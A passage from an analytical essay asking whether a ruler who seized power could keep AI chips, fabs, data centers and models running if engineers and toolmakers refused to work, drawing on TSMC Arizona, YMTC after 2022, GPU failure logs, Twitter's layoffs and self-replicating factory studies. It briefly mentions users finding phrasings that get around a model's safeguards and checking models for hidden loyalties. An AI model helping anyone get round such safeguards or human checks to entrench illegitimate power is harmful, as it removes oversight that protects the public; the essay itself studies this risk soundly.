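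The best evidence from a finished chip is Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom to run its models. In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI credits AI with speeding up design and verification, so that the team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from when OpenAI began hiring the team. Broadcom also reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, so it is unclear how much time AI saved. OpenAI has not claimed that AI invented the architecture.

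| Chip | AI's part | People's part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI processors | Placing large blocks (AlphaChip) | Almost everything else | In use |
| Jalapeño (OpenAI) | Exploring implementations, improving arithmetic circuits, speeding up verification | Architecture, with help from Broadcom | Working chips; deployment planned by the end of 2026 |
| VerCore (Verkor) | Code, tests and layout | 219-word description | Simulated |
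| VerTQ (Verkor) | Architecture, code, tests and layout | Goals and limits | Simulated |
| Redwood (Architect Labs) | Logic, verification and firmware | Specification | Runs on a reprogrammable chip |
| Frostbite (Architect Labs) | Architecture, logic and verification | Choice of programs to optimize for | Simulated |

Jalapeño also weakens the idea that new hardware gives kernel engineers more leverage. Using OpenAI's coding agent with its Astra model, the team got three models outside its original plan running fast within two months. On selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' code. But OpenAI had designed the chip to be easy to program, and the designers were there to explain it.

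### What people still sign off

Signoff is the last set of checks before tape-out. The layout must follow the fab's printing rules, match the intended circuit and run at the required speed. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), an agent took an analog circuit from its specification through these checks with no human help after the first prompt. The paper also reports several false passes, including a block that passed the check against the intended circuit even though some of its connections were missing. Independent recomputation and further checks caught these errors.

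Design software vendors have begun selling agents for this work. Synopsys's Autopilot has seven agents that work through signoff but leave approvals to people (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cadence claims "Level-5 autonomy" for its agent and says engineers can inspect and guide its work as needed (Evertiq, 2026, *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*). "Level-5 autonomy" is a marketing label, and Cadence has not shown that customers could dismiss their engineers.

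People still choose what to build, judge whether to trust the checks, and decide whether to spend tens of millions of dollars on masks. If all of a ruler's chip designers left, the fab could keep printing the current chip from existing masks.

### What people do in a fab

A fab builds up a chip in layers on a silicon wafer. Over about three months, the wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, in which machines lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light and etch away what isn't needed. Overhead vehicles carry the wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software chooses the next machine. Few of the people in a modern fab ever touch a wafer. They do other work:

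- Process engineers set the recipe for each step, such as the temperature, the gas flow and the time, and adjust it when results drift.
- Yield engineers find out why some chips fail. They compare the pattern of failures on a wafer with the machines it passed through.
- Equipment engineers and technicians clean the machines, replace worn parts and test the machines before they handle products again.

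Small changes in quality matter a great deal for AI chips because they are so large. In a common simple model, the share of good chips is

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the chip in square centimeters and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. At 0.1 defects, a phone processor of one square centimeter has a yield of 90%, and an AI processor of eight has 45%. If the defects double because nobody tunes the machines, the phone processor's yield falls to 82%, but the AI processor's falls to 20%. The real loss would be smaller, because designers include spare circuits and can sell a partly defective chip as a slower model.

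TSMC employed about 84,000 people at the end of 2024. It expects to employ about 6,000 at three fabs in Arizona, or roughly 2,000 per fab. That is twice the number of permanent jobs Meta has promised at its Hyperion data center. These figures leave out most of the toolmakers' and suppliers' staff. Fab staff also can't simply stop work for a week and resume. When a winter storm in February 2021 led the local utility to cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, the plant needed more than a month to return to nearly normal production, even though all of its staff were willing to help.

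After fabrication, the processor goes to a packaging plant, where machines mount it next to stacks of memory on a thin silicon base. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in large amounts. Packaging engineers keep the parts from warping as they heat up, and test engineers write the programs that sort working accelerators from defective ones. A ruler who controlled a fab would still need these engineers and the memory makers' staff.

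### How hard it is to move the skill

Much of what chip designers, fabrication workers and service technicians know is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing the work and nobody has written it down. For example, after technicians open an etching machine to clean it, they run test wafers until its results are stable, and the number of wafers needed can differ between two machines of the same model. An AI could direct a novice in changing a filter, but it would need access to the machine's history to advise on the test wafers.

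TSMC's move to Arizona suggests this skill is hard to transfer. In July 2023, its chairman, Mark Liu, complained of an "insufficient amount of skilled workers" to build a chip factory, and the company postponed production from late 2024 to 2025 (Fortune, 2023). It mainly lacked people who install machines, and it sent about 500 experienced workers from Taiwan to do the work and train Americans (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Postpones Mass Production at Arizona Fab to 2025*). According to EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*, Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, said people had refined this skill over decades in only a few places, mostly Taiwan and Korea.

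TSMC later said that the plant had started volume production in the last quarter of 2024 after all, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. So the skill transferred within about four years of the start of construction. But TSMC had trained many of its American engineers in Taiwan for a year or more, and around half of the plant's 2,200 employees in 2024 were Taiwanese. A ruler who seized a fab from an unwilling company could not count on the full cooperation that these teachers gave.

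### Toolmakers' engineers, parts and switches

Even TSMC relies on equipment makers to help maintain its machines. ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron sell most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, and their field engineers install the machines, do the more difficult repairs and update the software. Installing ASML's newest type of lithography machine takes about 250 engineers six months.

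The machines also need replacement parts that few companies can make. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, produce their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Tin gradually coats the mirror that collects the light, so technicians have to replace the mirror periodically. The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of the machines' main mirrors. A fab can stock some spare parts, but not all of them, and its owner can't know in advance which parts will fail.

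Toolmakers may also be able to shut down their machines remotely. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that ASML had told Dutch officials about this ability. Neither company has demonstrated it publicly. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control TSMC by force, because its fabs depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and diagnosis. Whoever seized the fabs could disconnect the machines from the internet to prevent a remote shutdown, but would also lose the toolmaker's remote help.

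### October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. It also required American companies, citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. This second rule came closer than any other event to a walkout in the chip industry. It gave two days' notice, according to eeNews Europe.

The main target was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that within days, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam were withdrawing staff or preparing to. The toolmakers stopped supporting machines already in the fab and suspended installing new ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China*. KLA also ended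 service for other advanced production lines in China, S&P Global reported.

In a memo that RANE (2022) describes, ASML told its American employees not to serve Chinese customers, directly or indirectly, but employees of other nationalities could continue. Evertiq reported that Americans at YMTC and other Chinese chipmakers resigned one after another. Many senior managers and research heads in the Chinese industry were American citizens or held green cards, so the fabs risked losing some of their leaders too.

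YMTC had prepared by trying to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could from its American suppliers in the preceding weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. It then had to install the new machines without the people who normally did so, and outsiders did not know whether its own engineers were qualified to service them.

YMTC kept making chips after the withdrawal. A year later, in October 2023, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a new YMTC memory chip with 232 layers and the highest storage density it had seen in a product on sale. Early in 2025, it found one with about 270 layers. By the third quarter of that year, YMTC was shipping more than a tenth of the world's flash memory, according to estimates by Counterpoint Research.

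The first year without the engineers was difficult, however. Press reports early in 2023 said that YMTC was cutting about a tenth of its staff, and its chairman later complained that it could not get parts for machines it had bought legally. The company also had other problems. Memory prices had collapsed worldwide. Apple had considered using YMTC's chips in up to 40% of its iPhones but had reportedly dropped the plan, and in December 2022 Washington put YMTC on a trade blacklist. Nobody has published output figures that would separate the effects of these problems.

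YMTC adapted by using its stock of parts, having its own engineers maintain the machines, and buying more from Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC. State-backed investors put in about $7 billion. The Chinese machines were not always as good as those they replaced, and the press reported in 2024 that lines using more of them produced chips with fewer layers and lower yields.

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, also kept producing chips. In August 2023, Huawei started selling a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometer process. SMIC makes far fewer such chips than TSMC, probably mainly because China has never been able to buy EUV machines.

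Many people and parts also stayed in China after the withdrawal. The rules allowed toolmakers to keep serving fabs that made older chips, and the US government gave Intel and the Korean memory makers one-year permits for their plants in China. By early 2024, Applied Materials and Lam each made more than 40% of their sales in China. YMTC could therefore look for experienced technicians at many local fabs with similar machines.

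A walkout by a toolmaker's service staff therefore seems to cause damage slowly, and a rich state with capable fab engineers can work around much of it. But YMTC kept most of its own workforce and had government backing and time to stock up. Nobody has tested what would happen if the fab's own engineers also left.

### Lee and Cotra on tacit knowledge

Lee had this untested case in mind when he guessed that restarting the world's fabs without their staff could take decades. In the same conversation, he and Cotra disagreed about how soon AI could acquire the staff's knowledge. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within about ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years. She replied that companies would train AI in these skills for profit, or that AI would relearn them by trial and error.

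Lee doubted that the profit would be so large. He assumed that fabs had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines, so replacing those people would save salaries but might not make the fab much faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and trained people are scarce outside a few countries. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspected that the real obstacle might be expertise that is hard to write down, which an AI would have to acquire.

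The Arizona case supports Lee's view of how much teaching the skill requires, though the teaching took years, not decades. The YMTC case partly supports Cotra, since YMTC's engineers learned to run machines without the people who had built them. But those engineers already knew most of the work, and an AI that took over an empty fab would not.

Trial and error is also slow in a fab. If a wafer takes three months to finish, an AI that waited for each result could try only about four versions a year. Engineers speed this up by testing a few steps at a time and running many variants at once, and AI could probably do that more systematically than people. It could also learn from the temperatures, pressures and gas flows that the machines log at every step. Some of what looks like tacit knowledge may be recoverable from those logs and the technicians' repair notes.

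TSMC and a few other companies own those records and guard them closely. An AI company would need their consent to train a model on the records, and it would need the fab's engineers to correct the model's mistakes during training. The engineers could refuse this work too, and they would have the most leverage before the training was complete. A ruler who seized the fab would get the logs, unless the staff had deleted them, but would have no one to explain them.

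## Keeping an existing AI system running versus advancing it

Keeping an AI system running means that today's models continue to answer at today's quality, while advancing it means training better models or adding chips. Cotra makes a similar distinction in Planned Obsolescence between AI systems that only avoid powering down and those that also grow. A ruler who can't restart a fab may need only the chips already in his data centers. If he needs them to last ten years, he might get by on repairs and spares.

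Much of engineers' work goes toward advancing AI systems rather than keeping existing ones running. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that people manually stopped training jobs 9,582 times, mainly to change the code or try new settings, which is unnecessary once a model is finished.

Training is also more fragile than serving. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job of that size at Meta would fail every 18 minutes. A conventional restart takes up to ten minutes, so the chips would spend only 44% of their time on useful work. The team raised this to 80% by letting healthy groups of chips continue while a failed group recovers. This required new communication software and specialists to write it, but a ruler who only serves models to users needs neither.

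### How fast a fleet of chips shrinks

Suppose that nobody ever replaces a broken chip. Meta's log of its Llama 3 training run gives a starting point. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 148 interruptions in 54 days to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory, 220 in all, on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. The yearly rate per GPU is

*r* = (220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.091

or about 9%. If each fault destroys one GPU and the rate never changes, the share of the fleet left after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), which is 64% after five years. But the GPUs sit in servers of eight, and one dead GPU can make the whole server useless for a job that needs all eight. If each fault costs a server, the rate is eight times as high, and 48% of the fleet is left after one year and 3% after five. (Counting all 268 GPU faults in the log, including the rarer kinds, would raise the rate per GPU to 11%.)

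How much chip failures matter depends on how many chips a usurper needs. An AI company serves millions of customers, and he could get by with fewer chips by cutting most of them off. If he needed only a tenth of the fleet, and each failure took out a whole server, the fleet would shrink to that size in a little over three years. If each failure took out only one GPU, that would take 25 years, and the chips would have worn out in other ways long before then.

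Both calculations are pessimistic because the log counts interruptions, not dead chips. Press reports often miss the difference. An AFP story on SpaceDaily gives the 9% as an annual failure rate, next to a claim that AI chips last only two or three years. Restarting the software or the machine clears many faults. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs that served language models for a year. The cluster had 58 incidents, and 50 needed only a restart or reboot. The other eight were failures of five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU.

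Larger services show the same pattern. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) covers 18 weeks of failures in a live service. Most of the failures left the GPUs usable, and the 4,443 restarts measured took a median of four minutes. Faults also recur on the same machines. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to just seven servers, so counting each interruption as a lost server would overstate the losses about fivefold.

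The table applies the same formula to other published rates.

| Fleet and assumption | Yearly rate | Left after one year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, each fault costs a GPU | 9% | 91% | 64% |
| Llama 3 run, each fault costs a server | 73% | 48% | 3% |
| Later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, each fault costs a GPU | 3% | 97% | 85% |
| Same run, each fault costs a server | 25% | 78% | 28% |
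| BLOOM training run, 384 GPUs | 14–27% | 76–87% | 26–51% |
| IBM's AI clusters | 24–60% | 55–79% | 5–30% |
| DumpsterCluster, GPUs only | 0.8% | 99% | 96% |

The later Meta figures come from Salpekar and colleagues and assume eight GPUs per server. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one or two GPU failures a week for BLOOM, an open language model. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month, many of which needed vendor repairs. That is presumably a share of servers rather than of GPUs. The rows therefore measure different things, and the DumpsterCluster figure is based on one failed GPU.

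*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GPU servers in the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer were available 99.5% of the time, but staff had to reset GPUs after many errors. One GPU kept producing memory errors for 17 days because nobody was monitoring it closely enough to reset it. The row in which 48% of the Llama 3 fleet is left after a year roughly describes a cluster that nobody even reboots. This part of the decay is the easiest to prevent, because a script or an AI agent can usually send the reboot command remotely.

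The formula also assumes a steady failure rate, but real rates vary. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) that failures in one of Meta's research clusters ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year. For a while the main cause was a bug in a driver, the software that controls the GPU, and later it was bad network links on a handful of servers. If people had not fixed the driver and removed those servers, the failure rate might have stayed high.

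Failure rates can also rise suddenly as hardware ages. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 GPUs, ran better than expected for its first two years. GPU failures began to climb in mid-2015, and at the peak Titan was losing 12 servers a day, equivalent to 23% a year. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) traces the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card, triggered mainly by heat. Nvidia no longer made the part, but the laboratory eventually found or ordered enough cards to replace 9,500. A ruler without Nvidia's cooperation could not have done this. A fleet with only one or two models of GPU is exposed to this kind of shared defect.

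Still, chips can last a long time. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the popular claim of a three-year limit to an anonymous interview. He reads the Titan data as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest position survived three years. He also notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Executives have reasons to sound optimistic about how long their equipment lasts, but this claim is specific and would be embarrassing if false.

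Owners often replace chips that still work. CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) cites experts who say AI chips are useful for training for 18 months to three years and for lighter work for several years after that. A ruler who trains no models can skip replacing chips when they stop being useful for training.

He might not need the manufacturer for repairs either. American rules bar Nvidia from servicing its most advanced chips in China, but about a dozen firms there repair them (The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*). They charge 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and sources in the trade say a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair (BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025)). So a boycott by the vendor alone would probably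 not shut down a fleet of GPUs in a country with a large electronics industry. The repair firms' technicians could refuse too, but there are many of them and their skills are less rare than a lithography engineer's.

### Software that nobody updates

Software needs maintenance even though it doesn't wear out, because people keep finding new ways to attack it. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites, published a fix for a serious security hole. The American credit agency Equifax failed to install it, and by May intruders were copying the records of about 147 million people. Since then attackers have become faster, and AI such as Mythos Preview can now find thousands of holes. *TrainMover* (2024) points out that AI training hardware needs frequent bug fixes and urgent security patches because it is new.

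A ruler could disconnect the cluster from the internet. That would keep out most intruders, though not an insider with a memory stick. It would also make the models much less useful to officials in other cities, unless he had a private network.

Certificates, the digital documents that prove a computer's identity to others, cause a different kind of failure because they expire on a known date. In December 2018 one expired inside Ericsson equipment, and about 32 million customers of the British phone company O2 lost mobile data for most of a day. In a common Kubernetes setup, internal certificates last one year, and the software renews them when engineers install an upgrade. If nobody upgrades for a year, the models keep running, but operators can no longer start or move anything until someone renews the certificates by hand. This takes minutes for a person who knows how, and an AI agent could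 also do it if it still had access.

Public websites get their certificates from outside companies, which could refuse to serve a usurper. Since March 2026, browsers have accepted new certificates for at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. A regime can issue its own certificates and make its officials' computers accept them, but foreign users would see a warning.

Licences are a smaller problem, since a ruler who has broken the constitution is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. Some products check for a valid licence and slow down or stop without one, so he would need a programmer, or an AI, to remove the check. Vendors also stop supporting old versions. Kubernetes releases get fixes for about 14 months, and Nvidia's longest-supported data center drivers get them for three years. The programs keep working after support ends. Many factories and hospitals ran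 Windows XP for years after Microsoft stopped routine support in 2014, at a growing risk of attack.

### Models that age

A model's weights don't change after training, so its abilities don't decline, but its knowledge becomes outdated. A model trained before a coup may still name the old government as the current one. Operators can correct this by putting the new facts into its instructions or letting it search recent documents, both of which are routine and need no training.

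Keeping up with people who try to evade or mislead an AI system is harder. Chinese internet users have long replaced banned words with others that sound the same, and censors update their lists to match. A model that screens messages might guess some new code words from context and miss others. People will also learn which phrasings get around its safeguards or make it give wrong answers. The usual remedy is a short round of extra training on new examples, which is much less work than building a new model. A small team could do it, or perhaps an AI agent with a good set of tests.

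### Twitter after the staff cuts

Twitter is the best-known case of a large online service that lost most of its engineers at once. When Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it had about 7,500 employees. He laid off about half of them within days, and more than a thousand others resigned in mid-November after he demanded that they commit to long hours. CNBC reported in January 2023 that about 1,300 working employees remained, fewer than 550 of them engineers, though Musk put the total at about 2,300. In April he told the BBC that the staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500.

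The site stayed up through the football World Cup, one of its busiest periods, which began days after the mass resignations, though many people, including some of the departing engineers, had expected it to collapse. It did become less reliable. The New York Times, using counts by the monitoring group NetBlocks, reported at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022.

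Most of the failures whose causes became public followed changes Twitter had made itself. On Christmas Eve, Musk began emptying a data center in Sacramento. He later told his biographer Walter Isaacson that this had been a mistake, because Twitter's code contained 70,000 references to the site. In February, an employee accidentally deleted data that controlled how often users could post, and the team familiar with that service had left in November, according to the newsletter Platformer. In March, links and images stopped working after a change to the system that outside programs use to reach Twitter. Platformer reported that a single engineer had been working on the project.

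Twitter kept developing new features. It started selling verification badges in November, withdrew them within days because impostors were buying them, and brought them back in December. It added view counts and longer posts that winter and video calls in October 2023. The company probably would have had fewer outages if it had built less. A ruler who wanted stability could stop making changes. Kokolis and colleagues' experience also suggests this would help, since they name software updates and new workloads among the reasons their failure rate kept changing.

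AI did not help Twitter run with fewer people, because ChatGPT came out a month after the takeover. Twitter shows how few people an established service needs when the owner keeps several hundred engineers of his choice, can bring in others from his car company Tesla, and faces no sabotage. In a walkout, by contrast, the staff decide who leaves. The February outage suggests that losing every member of one small team can do more harm than losing the same number of people spread across the company. No one knows what would have happened if the last 550 had also left.

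### When standing still is fatal

A ruler whose only opponents are domestic and have no strong AI can go years without improving his own. Models that can do the work of officials and informers in the first year can still do most of it in the fifth. Researchers therefore have little leverage over him if they refuse to build better models, but the operators and maintenance workers who keep the existing ones running still have theirs.

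Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make his position less secure. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best of them trailed the frontier by about three months on average. If that gap persists and the ruler's own models stop improving, his opponents could have equally capable ones within a season. They would have far fewer chips to run them on, which protects him for a while. Epoch AI has also estimated that better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. If the same were true of running models, which is uncertain, a ruler with 100 times his opponents' computing power would lose his advantage in about four and a half years:

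log₂(100) × 8 months ≈ 53 months

If he also lost 9% of his GPUs every year, that date would come only about four months sooner. On these assumptions, progress elsewhere weakens his position much faster than broken hardware does.

The ruler can download the same models. He would need someone, or some AI, to install them on his chips and check them for hidden loyalties, but he wouldn't need to train them. So the researchers' refusal to build constrains him much less when good open-weight models are available. It would constrain him more if developers stopped releasing their models or kept the strongest versions private.

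A rival state is more dangerous because it can keep advancing with its own engineers and has reasons to use the result against the ruler. The first effect would probably be in computer security, where the rival would use a newer model to look for vulnerabilities that the ruler's old model has to find and fix first. The rival also gets more computing from its electricity, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. Princeton University's technology policy center argues in *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) that an old chip is no longer worth running once newer chips are far enough ahead. A ruler can ignore that while his only concern is cost, but not in an arms race with a limited power supply.

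Even then, falling behind need not be fatal. North Korea has survived for decades with an economy a tiny fraction of its neighbors' because it has a large army, a protector in China and, more recently, nuclear weapons. A ruler with nuclear weapons could lag badly in AI and still deter an invasion, unless a rival's AI became good enough to disable the weapons. The risk also depends on how fast AI advances abroad. A frozen system would lose little if AI research stalled everywhere, but a year's delay could be decisive if research sped up because AI had taken it over elsewhere.

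| Who opposes the ruler | Refusal to operate | Refusal to maintain | Refusal to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic opponents without strong AI | Hours to weeks, if automation fails | Months for power and cooling, years for chips | Little effect |
| Domestic opponents with open-weight models | The same | The same, plus security holes their AI can find | Perhaps a few years, less if he can't use the same models |
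| A rival state at the frontier | The same, and a bad time for an outage | Days to weeks for urgent security fixes | Months to years, depending on progress abroad and his other defenses |

The times in the table are rough judgments. Builders also have more leverage before a takeover than after it, because a ruler who expects to face a rival state has to secure their cooperation, or an AI that can replace them, while he still depends on other people for nearly everything else.

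## Forecasts of fully automated production and self-replicating factories

A ruler who must keep improving his AI needs more and more chips, power stations and factories, and today these all require large workforces in many countries. Several researchers forecast that machines will eventually do this work, including building more machines. The idea dates to the 1940s, and some of the obstacles its early supporters identified remain.

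### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work out seriously how a machine could copy itself. He imagined a robot with an arm, surrounded by spare parts and following instructions on a tape. The robot picks up a part, tests whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if not. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second robot, then copies its tape into the new robot and switches it on.

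Von Neumann's robot first follows the instructions on its tape, then copies the tape without interpreting it. One tape is therefore enough, which answers an old objection that a self-replicating machine would need a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on without end. He later showed mathematically that a pattern on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, could build any pattern of that kind, including a copy of itself.

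The robot is supplied with ready-made parts, however, which hides most of the difficulty. In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), a NASA team remarked that reproduction would be very easy for a machine that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites an estimate that von Neumann's robot would have at least 32,000 parts.

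NASA became interested in self-replicating factories because of the cost of sending things to the Moon. At a workshop in June 1979, a group calculated that 100 tons of machinery there would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells as an ordinary factory, but less than 20 years if it first made copies of itself. That September, NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, said in a speech that the technology already existed and that development could take "a decade or so."

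The following summer, four participants in a ten-week NASA study designed such a factory. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon, grow using local materials, and eventually make more seeds. The team proposed starting with a computer and some robot arms that would assemble another computer and more arms from finished modules. Later versions would work from smaller and smaller components, and the last would also build the machines that make the components. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and NASA's new leaders did not fund the plan. His forecast therefore never got a fair test, although nobody else has built such a factory in the 45 years since.

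The team's milestones are still useful for judging claims about robots that build robots. The first is a system that can copy itself from parts and subassemblies. Later ones require it to start from feedstock such as metal bar, and then from raw materials. A plant where robots assemble robots from purchased motors and circuit boards would have reached only the first milestone.

### Closure and the last few percent

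The closure of a self-replicating factory is the share of its parts, materials and information that it can make for itself. Freitas and Merkle suggest imagining the factory taken to pieces. To copy itself fully, the factory must be able to make every piece, make enough of each fast enough, and supply its own energy and control.

Designers approach full closure by repeatedly finding a part that the factory can't make and adding a machine that makes it. Each new machine has parts of its own, and some of these may need yet another machine. Design studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves reached 90% to 96% closure. Engineers call the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts" because the factory has to get them from outside, as people do with vitamin C.

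The usual vitamin parts, which a self-replicating factory imports instead of making, are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They weigh little but take elaborate equipment to make. The balls in a good bearing have to match to within about a thousandth of a millimeter, so the factory needs grinding machines and gauges at least that accurate, and those machines need bearings too. Chips need the most equipment for their weight. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who pointed out that many tons of equipment produce only a few ounces of microchips.

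A lunar factory can reasonably import its chips, since at 96% closure each ton shipped from Earth supports 25 tons of factory. For an AI stack, chips are the main product, so a system that imports them leaves out the hardest part of the job. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that a factory needs nearly 100% closure, including the tools that make its parts. To avoid needing chips, Ellery would build the factory's computer from vacuum tubes, which a 3D printer could make. Such a computer might be able to steer a mining machine, but it could not run a large AI model. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors, and replacing each with a tube like those in the ENIAC computer of the 1940s would take more electricity than the United States uses on average.

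A ruler could stockpile vitamin parts, as YMTC did before the American toolmakers left, but growing production would use them up quickly. A stockpile of bearings and control chips that would last ten years at constant output would last only about three and a half years if output doubled every year.

A factory can have high closure, meaning it makes nearly all its own materials and parts, and still need people. In the decades after 1918, Henry Ford built a complex on the River Rouge near Detroit that made its own steel, glass, tires and engines from ore, coal and rubber that his company also supplied. Freitas and Merkle count it as close to 100% closure for making cars. Yet it employed tens of thousands of workers, who shut it down with a strike in April 1941. Ford signed its first union contract that June.

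The NASA team expected that some manufacturing work would not be worth automating. In those cases, engineers would have to redesign the process, or people would be "permanently incorporated as symbionts," supervising the factory on site or from Earth. Newer forecasts rest largely on the hope that AI will replace these supervisors. That would provide the information the factory needs for closure, or self-sufficiency, but it would still need physical parts such as bearings.

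### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) extend the idea from a single factory to the whole physical economy. They expect growth to speed up in three stages once AI can do all cognitive work.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | People following an AI's instructions | Tenfold output within a few years |
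| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines under AI control | The whole system copies itself about once a year |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Copies in days or weeks |

A tenfold rise in five years means growth of nearly 60% a year. During the Second World War, American industrial output more than doubled in about five years, with millions of unemployed people available to hire. The estimate for the first stage depends partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones, because AI instructions might bring everyone closer to the level of the best. David Manheim, quoted in a LessWrong reply to *The Industrial Explosion*, thinks the essay may greatly underestimate the gain, because a few workers could be many times better than the rest. That would help only where instructions can pass on what the best workers do. Instructions through an earpiece can't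 give a novice welder the manual skill of an experienced one, for example.

The second stage depends on how long a set of factories, robots and power stations would take to build an equivalent set. Davidson and Hadshar assume today's robots, materials and other physical technology for the one-year figure, but it also depends on AI that can run everything, including the repair of machines that break in unfamiliar ways.

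For the third stage they argue from experience curves, the regular fall in cost as total production grows, and from living things, some of which copy themselves in hours or days. Someone replying on LessWrong objects that evolution need not have produced the fastest possible replicator, so machines might copy themselves faster than living things do. This is fair, but fast replicators can also be narrow. Bacteria, for example, make only more bacteria, from food that is already around them. The third stage is much more speculative than the second, and a ruler would not need it.

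The first stage would give workers considerable power, because output would still depend on millions of people following instructions. Each would be easier to replace than a skilled technician, but a general strike would stop production. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in this kind of growth, and whether such a regime could lose the race to build the best AI but still win the race to expand industry. One plausible reason for the advantage is that a government that can ignore objections to new mines and power lines can build them faster.

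### Doubling times from economic data

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, derived a similar doubling time from government statistics. He used the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings. He assumed that robots and AI do all the work, production methods stay as they were in 2017, and the economy reinvests everything it makes. Von Neumann, in separate work, had found how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

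A much simpler formula shows what drives the answer:

*g* = *s*/*k* − *d*

Here *g* is the growth rate and *s* is the share of output that goes into new equipment. *k* is the value of equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output, and *d* is the share of them that wears out each year. This example uses invented values of 1.25 for *k* and 0.1 for *d*, which give a result close to Binder's. If the economy reinvests everything, it grows at 0.70 a year and doubles in about one year. If it reinvests a fifth, as Binder says rich countries now do, it grows at 0.06 a year and doubles in nearly twelve years. There is little point in reinvesting more today because the additional factories would soon run out of workers, a limit that robots would remove.

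Binder's full calculation gives a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Output would double every 20 months if people consumed half of it. If the economy instead reinvested everything but stopped burning fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years than one to double. Growth would start more slowly because machine tools are scarce and power stations take time to build. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. During those years, investors would compete for construction workers and machinery, and more people might work in factories than before. A strike by electricians or machinists would then hurt a ruler more than it does now.

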